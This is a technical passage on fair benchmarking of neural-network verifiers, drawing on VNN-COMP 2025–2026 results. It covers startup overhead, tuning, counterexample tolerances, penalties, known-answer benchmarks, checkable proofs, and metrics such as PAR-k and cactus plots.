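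A change of machine also makes progress hard to measure. PyRAT moved from m5 to g5 in 2026, so any improvement on its 2025 result might be due to the GPU or to the code. The same problem arose on a larger scale in 2021, the competition's second year. Tools were much faster than in 2020 on ACAS Xu and a shared image benchmark, but the 2020 competition had no standard hardware. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) leaves open how much of the speedup came from better algorithms rather than better machines.

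### Startup overhead

Before a verifier can begin verifying, it has to start its programming environment, load its libraries and perhaps prepare the graphics card. To measure this overhead, the VNN-COMP organisers run each tool on trivial networks and take its shortest running time. If a tool's overhead is o, they in effect extend its time limit from T to T + o seconds. Recent editions have awarded no points for speed, so this correction affects scores only by changing which runs time out.

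The table shows the overhead, in seconds, of the seven tools that took part in both 2025 and 2026.

| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| SobolBox | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| NeuralSAT | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| PyRAT | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| CORA | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| NNV | 14.2 | 8.2 |

The range was 0.9 to 14.2 seconds in 2025 and 0.9 to 10.9 seconds in 2026, when a newcomer, ACT, had the highest value. NNV's 14.2 seconds is 12% of the limit for ACAS Xu and 71% of the limit for safeNLP, though it would be negligible under a two-hour limit. Without a correction, NNV would have had under 6 seconds for each safeNLP instance.

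CORA's overhead fell from 10.9 seconds to 1.0, which suggests that overhead can change a great deal without any change in the verification method. NeuralSAT's overhead fell by almost half, even though both years' reports list the same version of its code and the same type of machine. Either one of the entries is wrong, or the same code started faster in a different software environment.

The correction is also rough. It removes only the fixed part of the overhead, but a network with 138 million parameters takes longer to load than a trivial one. When a run takes 6.3 seconds and 6.0 of those are overhead, a random variation of a few tenths of a second can double the corrected time or reduce it to zero. Such errors hardly affect solved rates, but they matter when counting how often each tool was fastest.

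Caching can also make run times harder to compare. SobolBox stores its sample points and computed output bounds to speed up later runs. Most ACAS Xu networks appear in four instances, so a tool that reuses earlier work could be slow on the first and fast on the rest. Its times would then depend on the order of the runs and on whether anyone had cleared the cache.

### Who chooses the settings

VNN-COMP entrants can choose different settings for each benchmark. NNV's developers choose whether to start with approximate or exact sets based on the size of a benchmark's networks and inputs. Agate's developer adjusted only the batch size, and NeuralSAT's developers report no tuning. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its winning competition version separately and recommends the main version for anything except reproducing the results, so a new user would download a slightly different program from the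 one that won.

König instead ran every tool with its default settings, reasoning that most practitioners would do the same. Verifiers often have dozens of settings, and the solvers inside them have many more, so tuning takes expertise and computing time that users may lack. Default results are better evidence of what a newcomer will get, while competition results are better evidence of what a method can achieve when experts run it. A comparison is untrustworthy when researchers tune their own tool but run its rivals with default settings. A fairer design would give every tool the same tuning time, on instances that don't count towards the result.

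VNN-COMP's hidden test instances limit the effect of tuning. When developers choose settings for the CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, they know the two networks but not which images the organisers will draw. They can still tune their settings to the networks' size and typical difficulty.

ACAS Xu has no such protection because its list of instances is fixed and public. A developer could try several settings on every instance and keep whichever works best for each property. A perfect score would then show that the tool can solve these 186 problems, but it would be weaker evidence that the tool can handle a new ACAS Xu property. One remedy would be to shift the bounds of each input region by a small random amount after teams submit their tools. The organisers listed reducing tuning as a goal in 2022, and it remains one in 2026.

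### Programming language and solver library

Published comparisons often credit an algorithm with differences that may come from its implementation. In Bunel and colleagues' experiments, Reluplex and Planet were written in C++ and solved their linear programs with the free library GLPK, while the group's own methods were written in Python and used Gurobi. C++ generally runs faster than Python, which would favour the older tools, but Gurobi is generally faster than GLPK, which would favour the new ones. Nobody measured either effect, so we cannot tell which was larger.

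Bunel and colleagues avoided this problem in some comparisons by testing several versions of their own program that shared a language and a library and differed in one component, such as the rule for choosing where to split. Their comparison with Planet is harder to interpret because the two programs differed in language and library. One version of their program split on the states of ReLU units and used the same relaxation, as Planet does, but performed much better. They attributed this to recomputing all the bounds for every subproblem.

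The number of subproblems depends far less on the speed of the code than running time does, so it is useful evidence here. Bunel and colleagues found that their methods needed far fewer subproblems on 20 ACAS Xu properties, which supports their explanation. Faster code probably would not have let Planet catch up, because if every round of splitting doubles the work, a tenfold speed-up would have allowed only about three more rounds.

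The implementation of a method can greatly affect how many instances it solves, as NNV and n2v show. The same group at Vanderbilt University wrote NNV in MATLAB and its successor, n2v, in Python, and both use the same kinds of sets. In 2026 NNV solved 177 ACAS Xu instances and n2v only 118. The language may not be the cause, since n2v also has a different linear-programming library and a different search for counterexamples. Anyone who had tested only n2v would have underestimated what these methods can do.

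Software that connects tools to benchmarks can also distort results. König ran the CPU tools through DNNV, a program that translates networks and properties into each tool's own format, but DNNV's version of VeriNet lagged behind the standalone one. Another CPU tool, Neurify, solved only 871 of the 2,500 instances on digit networks. Most of its failures were on networks that take three-dimensional images, and Neurify accepts only images with two or four dimensions. Its low solved rate therefore measures compatibility more than the strength of its algorithm.

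The cleanest comparison runs an existing tool with and without one added component on the same machine. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) does this with α,β-CROWN and reports that the added step takes between 0.2% and 6% of the total running time. Its experiments used 96 processor cores, an A100 graphics card and 128 GB of memory for each benchmark. The difference between the two versions is still informative, but the running times are not directly comparable with those from VNN-COMP's smaller machines.

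### A checklist for reproducible timings

In 2026 the VNN-COMP organisers released their evaluation platform, which lets anyone run the competition's procedure in a software container on their own server. A container reproduces the software but not the speed of the machine, so a report on a comparison still has to state:

- the time limit for each instance, whether the tools knew it, and whether it refers to elapsed time or to processor time added up over all cores;
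- the memory limit, for both the main memory and the graphics card;
- the exact processor and graphics card, the number of cores available to each run, and how many runs shared the machine;
- each tool's startup overhead, how the testers measured it, and whether they corrected the times or the limits for it;
- whether the times include loading and converting the network, and whether the testers emptied caches between runs;
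- the version of each tool that actually ran, including any changes made for the comparison and any program used to translate the inputs;
- the versions of the programming language, solver libraries and graphics drivers, and whether the tool computed with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers;
- every setting that differed from the default, who chose it, on which instances, and with how much computing time;
- the random seeds and the number of repeated runs, since many tools begin with a randomised search for counterexamples;
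- the time and outcome of every run, with separate labels for timeouts, memory failures, other crashes and unsupported networks.

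## Deciding what counts as solved: counterexamples, wrong answers and rounding

A verifier's log records an answer for each run, but a solved rate should count only the correct ones. The people running a comparison rarely know the correct answers in advance, so they need rules for deciding which answers to accept. In VNN-COMP 2025, changing such a rule by one-millionth moved a tool from first place to last on one benchmark.

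### Why violations are easier to check than proofs

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. For the modified toy network from the first section, which violates y > −5 in one corner, a verifier might report the input (2, 2). A reader can confirm the violation without trusting the verifier by checking that both numbers lie between −2 and 2 and computing y = −14. The same check takes a single run of the network even for an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

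A "proved" answer usually comes with no evidence that can be checked. It may rest on bounds for a hundred thousand subproblems, none of which the verifier has kept. A second verifier can repeat the work, but it may time out or have the same bug. There is probably no short certificate for every "proved" answer. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP because the states of the units at a counterexample serve as a short certificate. Equally short certificates for the absence of counterexamples would exist in every case only if NP equalled coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

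Bunel and colleagues therefore required a valid counterexample for every reported violation. If the input a solver returned did not break the property, they did not count the instance as solved, even when the property was in fact violated. Under this rule, they did not count several CollisionDetection instances as solved for BlackBox, their simplest baseline, which gives Gurobi a direct encoding of the problem. BlackBox's answers on these instances were correct, since its invalid counterexamples were all for properties that were violated.

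The cause was the numerical tolerance that optimisers apply when handling ReLU units. The mixed-integer encoding includes the constraint x ≤ uδ, where x is the unit's output, u is an upper bound and δ is 0 when the unit is inactive. If an optimiser accepts δ = 0.00001 as zero and u is 10,000, a unit that should output 0 can output 0.1. The solver then finds a "counterexample" that the real network does not reproduce. Three of the four mixed-integer variants that Bunel and colleagues tested failed in this way because they stopped at the first solution whose output reached the threshold. The fourth used Gurobi to minimise the output, stopped only when the output had passed the threshold, and solved all 500 properties.

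If two tools disagree in VNN-COMP, a reported violation counts as correct if and only if the tool that reported it supplies a valid counterexample. The organisers run the network on the submitted input to compute the output themselves. Brix and colleagues report that in 2024 some tools' counterexample files lacked the network's output or gave one that differed from the organisers' result. The rules were ambiguous about such cases, so the organisers ignored all submitted outputs and used their own. An appendix gives a ranking that penalises missing and incorrect outputs.

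Under this rule, a false proof is accepted until someone finds a counterexample. In 2024 the competition version of Marabou, a verifier from the group behind Reluplex, turned out to be unsound on vision transformers. It passed the problem to Gurobi, which could report that no counterexample existed where the developers expected one. Members of the competing α,β-CROWN team helped find the fault. The scoring was unlikely to reveal it because the benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all the instances with known counterexamples.

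### Penalties and the value of a guess

A correct answer earns 10 points in VNN-COMP, whether it is a proof or a violation. A wrong one costs 150, and a timeout, a crash or an "unknown" scores 0. If a tool's answers are wrong with probability p, each is worth on average

10(1 − p) − 150p = 10 − 160p

points. Guessing pays as long as p is below 1/16, or 6.25%. One error cancels 15 correct answers.

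The 150-point penalty for a wrong answer is enough to deter blind guessing on ACAS Xu. A program that answered "proved" on all 186 instances would be right on 139 and wrong on 47, for a total of −5,660 points. But guessing can still earn points if the program first searches for counterexamples and answers "proved" only when it finds none. It would earn 1,390 points for the true properties and lose 150 for each violation it missed, so even if it missed 9 of the 47, its guesses would earn a net 40 points.

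SobolBox, the sampling tool whose developer describes its "unsat" answers as unsound, shows that this can work in practice. In 2025 it found 43 of the 47 violations, gave 118 correct "unsat" answers and received one penalty. It scored 1,460 points, more than NNV, which made no errors but solved only 110 instances.

The deterrent is weaker still on instances where nobody knows the answer, because a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Suppose a share v of a tool's "proved" answers are false and other tools find valid counterexamples for a share d of those. Each "proved" answer then earns 10 − 160vd points on average. If a quarter of the answers are false and other tools find counterexamples for one in five of those, the tool gains an average of 2 points per guess. Guessing earns the most on hard benchmarks, where proofs are also most valuable.

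The effect of an error also depends on the size of the benchmark. A tool's score is its points as a percentage of the best tool's points, with negative totals replaced by 0. In 2025, CORA received one penalty on cersyve, a set of 12 control problems. It solved the other 11, but the penalty brought its total to −40 points and its score to 0. Without the penalty, it would have scored 91.7. On safeNLP, which has 1,080 instances, a single penalty lowered CORA's score by 1.4 percentage points. A developer who expects a tool to solve nothing on a benchmark can let it guess freely, since its score cannot fall below 0.

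In a private comparison, reporting the number of wrong answers separately is safer than subtracting points for them. Someone certifying an aircraft controller may reject a verifier after a single false proof, however many instances it has solved, while an engineer searching for faults during development may care much less.

### How a tolerance of one-millionth changed the 2025 results

A counterexample found on one machine can fail when checked on another, because rounding can make the same network give slightly different outputs for the same input. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer adds first, and to 1 if it subtracts first. A graphics card and an ordinary processor may add a layer's terms in different orders. Searches for counterexamples often stop as soon as the output crosses the safety threshold, so a difference in the last few digits can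 put it back on the safe side.

In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on the machine where they were generated but not in the evaluation environment. Kaulen and colleagues write that they had not discovered this problem in earlier competitions. They scored the results twice, once with zero tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed the specification by up to 10⁻⁶. The table shows the largest effects, with α,β-CROWN on CIFAR-100 for comparison.

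| Benchmark and tool | Proved, zero tolerance | Penalties | Score | Proved, 10⁻⁶ | Penalties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, NNV | 190 | 0 | 100 | 171 | 19 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN | 100 | 0 | 67.9 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| SoundnessBench, NeuralSAT | 12 | 0 | 84.0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| SoundnessBench, CORA | 18 | 0 | 36.0 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| safeNLP, SobolBox | 795 | 21 | 64.4 | 413 | 403 | 0 |
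| MetaRoom, PyRAT | 97 | 0 | 100 | 95 | 2 | 68.7 |

The number of penalties across the whole regular track rose from 62 to 495. NNV and nnenum swapped places in the overall ranking, but the top four stayed the same. The results on ACAS Xu did not change.

The strict scoring did not take points away from tools whose counterexamples failed the exact check. Every tool has the same number of violations under both scorings, and only the number of proofs differs. The tolerance effectively decided whether a counterexample could overturn another tool's proof.

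As a result, the strict scoring accepted contradictory answers. On the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, NNV received credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 violations, so both must have received points for opposite answers on at least 19 instances. With the tolerance of 10⁻⁶, those 19 proofs became errors, and NNV's total fell from 1,900 points to −1,140 (1,710 for the remaining proofs minus 2,850 in penalties). α,β-CROWN had 1,290 points both times, but its score rose from 67.9 to 100 because scores are percentages of the highest total, which was no longer NNV's 1,900.

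The benchmark's construction gives a separate reason to doubt NNV's proofs. Its proposers kept some instances with known counterexamples, roughly 18% of the total, which would be around 36 of the 200. If all 190 of NNV's proofs were correct, at most 10 instances could have counterexamples, so some of the proofs were almost certainly false, whatever tolerance is used.

Most of NNV's methods compute reachable sets, but its one probabilistic method uses conformal prediction, which runs the network on sample inputs to predict a range for its outputs on new inputs. This method works better on large networks, but a range that holds for nearly every input can still miss a rare counterexample, such as the unsafe corner of the modified toy network.

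The developers do not say on which benchmarks they used conformal prediction, so it is unclear whether this method produced the 190 answers. NNV took between 74.7 and 79.6 seconds on every CIFAR-100 instance it answered, which is consistent with a procedure that processes a fixed number of samples. α,β-CROWN, by comparison, took about 7 seconds on some instances and nearly a minute on others. But a reachable-set method that always makes the same single pass through the network could also have nearly constant running times.

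The results on YOLO, an object-detection benchmark in the extended track, are open to a similar doubt. NNV reported 71 proofs there, ten more than α,β-CROWN, and came first under both scorings. No tool found a counterexample to any of the instances, so the scoring could not have detected a false proof.

SobolBox's results on safeNLP are less ambiguous. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 instances, proving 433 and finding counterexamples for 647. The strict scoring credited SobolBox with 795 proofs, so at least 362 of these must have been wrong. Its solved rate of 93.5% was the third-highest on the benchmark. With the tolerance, 382 of the proofs were counted as errors and the solved rate fell to 58.1%. SobolBox's developer had openly described these answers as unsound, so the scoring was at fault for counting them as proofs. A comparison that includes such a tool should list its "proved" answers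 in a separate column.

The looser scoring may have been unfair to PyRAT on MetaRoom, a benchmark about camera movements. PyRAT lost first place there because two of its proofs conflicted with counterexamples accepted only under the tolerance. PyRAT's developers say that its bounds account for floating-point rounding. If the two properties hold by less than one-millionth, PyRAT lost 300 points for correct proofs. The published results are not enough to tell whether they do.

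### The 2026 rule for counterexamples

For 2026 the organisers separated the decision about whether a counterexample earns points from the decision about whether it can overturn a proof. The earlier rule had combined them. Ladner and colleagues describe the procedure.

1. The submitted input must satisfy the original input constraints exactly. In the toy problem, an input of 2.0000001 would fail, whatever the network's output.
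2. The organisers run the network on this input in a fixed environment, with specified versions of ONNX Runtime, ONNX and Python. The run uses the processor rather than the graphics card.
3. If the resulting output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is correct. It earns 10 points, and any tool that reported the property as proved receives a penalty.
4. If the output misses the threshold by no more than 10⁻⁴, the counterexample is "correct with tolerance". It earns the full 10 points but cannot be used to penalise another tool.

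The rule changed because applying a tolerance to the constraints alters the problem. For example, the original toy network's lowest output is −4, so the property y > −4.00005 is true by a margin of 0.00005. A counterexample would need an output of −4.00005 or less. The input (2, 2) gives −4, which is too high, but a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would accept it. A tool that had correctly proved the property would then lose 150 points, whereas under the 2026 rule its proof stands.

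But the tool that reported the violation also receives 10 points, so opposite answers can both count as solved. Under this rule, a tool can earn points for a false violation if the property holds by less than 10⁻⁴, and a false proof goes unpenalized if other tools find only borderline counterexamples. If the rule had applied in 2025, NNV might well have kept its 190 proofs on CIFAR-100, since the counterexamples to 19 of them had already failed an exact check.

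Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that it does not remove the underlying problem. The reference run also rounds its numbers, so it does not compute the exact network that most verification algorithms assume. A fixed environment makes the result reproducible, but the result may not hold in other environments. The check also runs on whichever machine the tool's team chose. The m5 and g5 machines have different processors, so an input very close to the boundary could in principle pass for one team and fail for another.

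A fixed tolerance also covers fewer rounding steps when a network's outputs are larger. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 1 are about 0.0000001 apart, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ covers hundreds of steps. Near 1,500, the threshold in ACAS Xu property 1 before rescaling, they are about 0.00012 apart, so the tolerance is smaller than one step. A tolerance that depended on the size of the outputs would be more consistent across networks.

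Anyone running a comparison can avoid much of this trouble by publishing, for each counterexample, the input and the margin by which it breaks the property. Readers can then apply their own tolerance, just as published running times let them apply their own time limit. Tools can also keep searching briefly after they cross the threshold, to find a counterexample that breaks the property by a wider margin. Kaulen and colleagues suggest research on counterexamples that hold across different hardware, though these will not always exist, since some properties fail only by a tiny amount.

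### Benchmarks with known answers

Organisers can catch wrong answers without relying on rival tools if they know the correct answers in advance. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the SAT ReLU benchmark for this purpose. It starts from 100 random 3-SAT formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and it is satisfiable if each variable can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable.

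Manino turned each formula into a ReLU network with one hidden layer, which has one unit per clause and two per variable. A construction with the same number of units works as follows. The inputs lie between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the clause above, a unit computes

max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂),

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of all the clause units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

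Without a further condition, an input such as 0.5 could satisfy a clause and its opposite halfway. The second output, y₂, prevents this by adding up

max(0, xᵢ) − max(0, 2xᵢ − 1)

over all the variables. This expression is 0 when xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1, and positive in between. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 therefore exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied. The counterexamples are isolated points, which random sampling has practically no chance of hitting.

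On SAT ReLU in 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100 instances. PyRAT found all 50 violations but gave only 9 proofs. SobolBox found 10 violations, gave no correct proofs and received 33 penalties, for a total of −4,850 points. The results do not show whether penalties were for false proofs or invalid counterexamples, but since SobolBox had no correct proofs, many of its penalties may have been for invalid counterexamples. A perfect result on SAT ReLU is reassuring but limited evidence of soundness, because its networks are small and artificial, have no convolutional layers and do not resemble trained classifiers.

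SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team based on *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024), is closer to ordinary practice. It is meant to catch verifiers that wrongly report "proved", an error that looks like a success on most benchmarks when no one can find a counterexample. Some of its properties have hidden counterexamples designed to evade standard attacks such as projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the input to bring the output closer to a violation. The networks use only common layer types, so an unusual format is unlikely to explain a tool's error.

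All 50 instances in 2025 had counterexamples, so every reported proof was false. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, NeuralSAT found 30 and reported 12 proofs, and CORA found none and reported 18 proofs. The strict scoring counted these 30 false proofs as correct, giving NeuralSAT a score of 84.0 and CORA 36.0. With the tolerance of 10⁻⁶, NeuralSAT had −1,500 points and CORA had −2,700, and both scored 0.

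The strict scoring ignored the benchmark's known answers and relied on counterexamples from the tools, so it rewarded the error that the benchmark was built to detect. Kaulen and colleagues say that the organisers will explore using the known answers as the ground truth. This would expose false proofs even if no tool found a usable counterexample.

Whoever builds the benchmark has to choose how far a planted counterexample violates the property. If the margin is wide, the counterexample holds on every machine, but attacks may find it easily. If the margin is tiny, it is better hidden but may disappear when another machine runs the network. The only tool to solve the whole benchmark came from the team that had proposed it, which knew best how the counterexamples were hidden. The number of violations each tool found is therefore weaker evidence of its strength, though the false proofs are still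 errors.

### Proofs that another program can check

Test problems with known answers expose a verifier's faults only on those problems. To catch errors on a user's own network, the verifier could produce a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. Kaulen and colleagues list mandatory proofs for "unsat" answers as a longer-term goal of the competition. They cite a growing literature that includes *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 rules still awarded 10 points for a "proved" answer without evidence.

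The toy network shows what such a proof could contain. A counterexample to y > −5 would need a + b ≥ 5, but the two inequalities from the linear relaxation add up to a + b ≤ 4. The verifier only has to list the inequalities to add and the multiplier for each, which is 1 in every case here. The checker confirms that each inequality follows from the network and that their sum is a contradiction. This check does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers.

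If the verifier branches, each final subproblem needs its own list of multipliers, so the proof grows with the number of final subproblems. The checker also has to confirm that the subproblems cover the whole input region. The proof by interval arithmetic in the first section would need four lists, one for each quarter of the square.

A rough calculation shows how large a proof for ACAS Xu could be. Each unit that can be active or inactive contributes three inequalities to the relaxation. With 300 such units, a subproblem may need about 1,000 multipliers, or 8 kilobytes at 8 bytes each. A search with 100,000 final subproblems would produce about 800 megabytes for one instance. The relaxation also depends on lower and upper bounds for each unit, which need their own proofs. If the verifier recomputes these bounds for every subproblem, as Bunel and colleagues' method does, the proof could become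 hundreds of times larger. A practical format has to share bounds between subproblems or let the checker recompute them.

A comparison would then need a rule for which running times to count. A verifier that writes 800 megabytes to disk within a limit of 116 seconds does more work than one that prints a single word, and a checker that takes an hour may be acceptable to a certification authority but not in a competition with thousands of instances. It would make sense to report the verifier's time with and without proof production, and the checking time separately.

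Rounding is less of a problem for the checker than for the verifier. Adding valid inequalities with nonnegative multipliers always gives another valid inequality, even if rounding has made the multipliers slightly suboptimal. The checker can therefore redo the additions in exact arithmetic, which is slower, and accept the proof if there is still a contradiction. Such a proof would apply to the network computed in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues exploited the gap between that network and the deployed one, and the proof would cover the deployed network only if the inequalities also allowed for its rounding.

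A less demanding test can already catch some faulty proofs. ACT, a 2026 entrant from the University of New South Wales, runs the network on sample inputs and checks each unit's value against the bounds it has computed. If ACT has calculated that a unit never exceeds 4 and a sample gives 4.2, the bound is wrong, and so is any proof that relies on it. The test needs no counterexample to the property, so it can reveal a bug even when the property is true. Passing the test does not prove that the bounds are right, because untested inputs may still violate them.

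## Computing solved rates, times and scores

After the testers have decided which answers to accept, the solved rate takes one division. If a tool correctly proves P properties and finds valid counterexamples to V others on a list of N instances, then

R = (P + V) / N.

N includes instances on which the tool times out, crashes, answers "unknown" or gives a wrong answer. It also includes instances whose network the tool cannot read, because leaving them out would raise its solved rate and give each tool a different list of instances.

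A reader can usually recover a count from a published percentage by multiplying it by N and rounding to a whole number, then dividing by N to check. For example, the 79.26% and 98.40% that Bunel and colleagues report correspond to 149 and 185 of 188 instances. Each instance accounts for 0.53 percentage points, so two decimal places are enough to identify the count, whereas a rate of "79%" could mean 148 or 149.

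A single solved rate can also fail to show where two methods differ. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) compares two rules for choosing where to split, IOG and BE, on 163 ACAS Xu instances with a three-hour time limit. IOG solved 159 (97.5%) and BE solved 161 (98.8%). Both rules solved all 129 instances of properties 1, 3 and 4, so the whole difference comes from property 2, where IOG solved 30 of 34 instances and BE solved 32.

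### Why proofs and violations need separate columns

A tool can be good at finding counterexamples and poor at proofs, or the reverse, so its solved rate can depend on the mix of answers in the benchmark. In König's tests of five CPU tools on ReLU networks, the tools together solved 1,913 of the digit instances, and 1,744 of those (91%) were proofs. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 they together solved 972 instances, of which 946 (97%) were counterexamples. The tool nnenum solved 1,754 digit instances but only 76 on the photographs. The networks also differ in size and design, so the mix of answers may not be the main reason for this gap, but readers who see only the totals can't tell that the mix changed.

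With separate counts, readers can also adjust a result to their own problems. ACAS Xu has 139 true properties and 47 false ones in the VNN-COMP version, so a tool that proves a share r_P of the true ones and refutes a share r_V of the false ones has a solved rate of

R = (139 r_P + 47 r_V) / 186.

In 2025 NNV proved 51% of the true properties and refuted 83% of the false ones, for an overall solved rate of 59%. An engineer who expects half of all properties to fail, as might happen early in development, would weight the two shares equally and get a rate of 67%.

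The 2026 results on ACAS Xu contain a more extreme case. Agate and SuperSimple solved similar shares of the instances, 45.7% and 49.5%, but SuperSimple's 92 credited answers were 54 proofs and 38 violations, while all 85 of Agate's were proofs. Agate also received 46 penalties. Ladner and colleagues count missing counterexamples together with incorrect results, so Agate may have found violations but failed to supply usable counterexamples.

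### Average times and the cost of a timeout

Averaging a tool's time over only the instances it solved favours tools that stop early on hard instances. Take the invented tools A and B from the discussion of time limits, and suppose that A takes 5 seconds on each of the seven instances it solves. Tool B solves all ten within two hours, in 4,715 seconds altogether, so its average is 471.5 seconds against A's 5. B's three slowest instances account for 4,300 of those seconds, so its developer could bring the average down to 59 seconds by making it stop early on them.

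One remedy is to average only over instances that every tool solved. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* does this for a related measure, search depth on property 2, using only the networks that both rules could verify. This compares the tools on the same instances, but it leaves out the hard ones, and the common set shrinks as tools are added. König's five CPU tools had only 42 solved instances in common out of 2,500 on the digit networks, and none on the photographs.

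König instead averages over the instances that at least one tool solved, and enters the full limit of 3,600 seconds for each timeout. A tool's average therefore still depends on which other tools took part. On digit networks with the smooth activation function tanh, VeriNet was the only CPU tool König could use. It solved 556 of 600 instances, in an average of 55 seconds. The average excluded the other 44 because no tool had solved them. Counting them at 3,600 seconds each would have raised it to 315 seconds. If another tool had solved some of the 44, VeriNet's average would have been higher even though its own results were the same.

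The *penalised average runtime*, or PAR-k, keeps every instance and charges k times the limit for each failure:

PAR-k = (sum of the times on solved instances + k × T × number of unsolved instances) / N.

Researchers who compare solvers for logical formulas often use k = 2. In an example from *AutoSAT* (2024) with a 100-second limit, a solver takes 80 seconds to solve one instance and fails on two others. Its PAR-2 is (80 + 200 + 200)/3 = 160 seconds.

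Which tool ranks first can depend on k. With a ten-minute limit, tool A solves seven of the ten instances in a total of 35 seconds, and tool B solves eight in a total of 815 seconds.

| Measure | Tool A | Tool B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAR-1 | 183.5 s | 201.5 s | A |
| PAR-2 | 363.5 s | 321.5 s | B |
| PAR-10 | 1,803.5 s | 1,281.5 s | B |

B spends 780 more seconds on the instances it solves but has one fewer timeout, which saves 600 × k seconds. The two tools tie when k = 780/600 = 1.3.

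The formula can also be written as

PAR-k = PAR-1 + (k − 1) × T × (1 − R),

so raising k only adds weight to the share of unsolved instances. If one tool has both the lower PAR-1 and the higher solved rate, no larger k can reverse the order. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) compares three methods on 240 instances with a limit of 300 seconds and treats the unchanged order at k = 1, 2 and 10 as a sign of robustness. But the methods solved 213, 175 and 89 instances and had PAR-1 values of 54, 96 and 196 seconds, so the order could not have changed. König's averages on ReLU networks also put the tools in the same order as the solved counts. A tester only has to worry about k when the two orders disagree, and then k should reflect what a timeout costs the user. With k = 1, the user loses nothing but the waiting time. With k = 10, the measure is close to a solved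 rate expressed in seconds: penalties make up 94% of the best method's PAR-10 in the automata example.

Wrong answers need a penalty at least as large as the one for timeouts. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), which uses a 900-second limit, the tools returned nearly all their wrong verdicts and almost a third of their inconclusive ones within the first few seconds. Counting those runs at their actual times would make the least reliable tools look fast.

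It is also safer to compute PAR-k for each benchmark separately, because one timeout on VGGNet16, where the limit averages 20 minutes, adds as much penalty time as 60 timeouts on safeNLP, where the limit is 20 seconds.

### Drawing and reading a cactus plot

A cactus plot shows the solved count at every time limit. Each tool's curve plots the times of its correct answers from shortest to longest, with the first time above 1, the second above 2, and so on. Tool B's curve starts at 20 seconds above 1 and climbs to 3,000 seconds above 10. Tool A's curve is flat at 5 seconds and ends above 7. The vertical axis is usually logarithmic, because times on one benchmark can range from hundredths of a second to minutes.

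A curve that reaches further right means the tool solved more instances, and a lower curve means it needed less time to solve the same number. The number of instances a tool solved within 116 seconds is how far right its curve gets before crossing a horizontal line at that height, which is 6 for B and 7 for A. Some papers, including those by Bunel and colleagues and by König, put time along the bottom and the share of solved instances up the side, so a higher curve is better in their plots.

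Each tool's times are sorted separately, so the fifth point on one curve and the fifth on another may belong to different instances. Two tools could even have identical curves without solving any of the same instances. A scatter plot compares two tools on each instance, using one point per instance, with one tool's time on each axis and timeouts placed at the limit. In König's scatter plot of BaDNB and α,β-CROWN for the photographs, the points spread widely on both sides of the diagonal, although BaDNB solved 504 more instances. Many instances that were slow for one tool were fast for the other.

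The left end of a cactus plot often shows mostly startup time. In the 2025 results of Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN takes about 6.3 seconds on the easiest ACAS Xu instances, and its startup overhead is 6.0 seconds. In the 2026 results, it takes about 0.3 seconds on such instances, with an overhead of 5.6 seconds. Evidently only the 2025 times include startup, so putting both years on one plot would make the tool appear to have become twenty times faster on easy problems.

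Wrong answers should not appear on the curve of solved instances. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* plots correct, incorrect and inconclusive verdicts as three separate curves, which makes an early cluster of errors visible.

### The VNN-COMP score

VNN-COMP combines benchmarks of very different sizes into one ranking by adding up each tool's benchmark scores, which are its points as a percentage of the best tool's. These are the 2025 results on ACAS Xu:

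| Tool | Proved | Violated | Wrong | Points | Score | Solved rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 139 | 47 | 0 | 1,860 | 100.0 | 100.0% |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 47 | 0 | 1,860 | 100.0 | 100.0% |
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 | 1,860 | 100.0 | 100.0% |
| PyRAT | 139 | 46 | 0 | 1,850 | 99.5 | 99.5% |
| CORA | 137 | 46 | 0 | 1,830 | 98.4 | 98.4% |
| SobolBox | 118 | 43 | 1 | 1,460 | 78.5 | 86.6% |
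| NNV | 71 | 39 | 0 | 1,100 | 59.1 | 59.1% |

SobolBox lost 150 of its 1,610 points for one wrong answer, which lowered its score from 86.6 to 78.5. For the tools without errors, the score equals the solved rate here only because the best tools solved every instance. On the 2026 Challenging Certified Training benchmark, by contrast, α,β-CROWN scored 100 by solving 38 of 60 instances, and NeuralSAT scored 52.6 by solving 20, a third of the benchmark.

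Every benchmark is worth 100 points, so an instance counts for more in a benchmark with fewer instances. When the best tool solves everything, one more correct answer adds 0.09 points to the score on safeNLP, 0.54 on ACAS Xu and 8.3 on cersyve, which has 12 instances. A developer with limited time would gain more points by solving one more cersyve instance than fifteen more from ACAS Xu.

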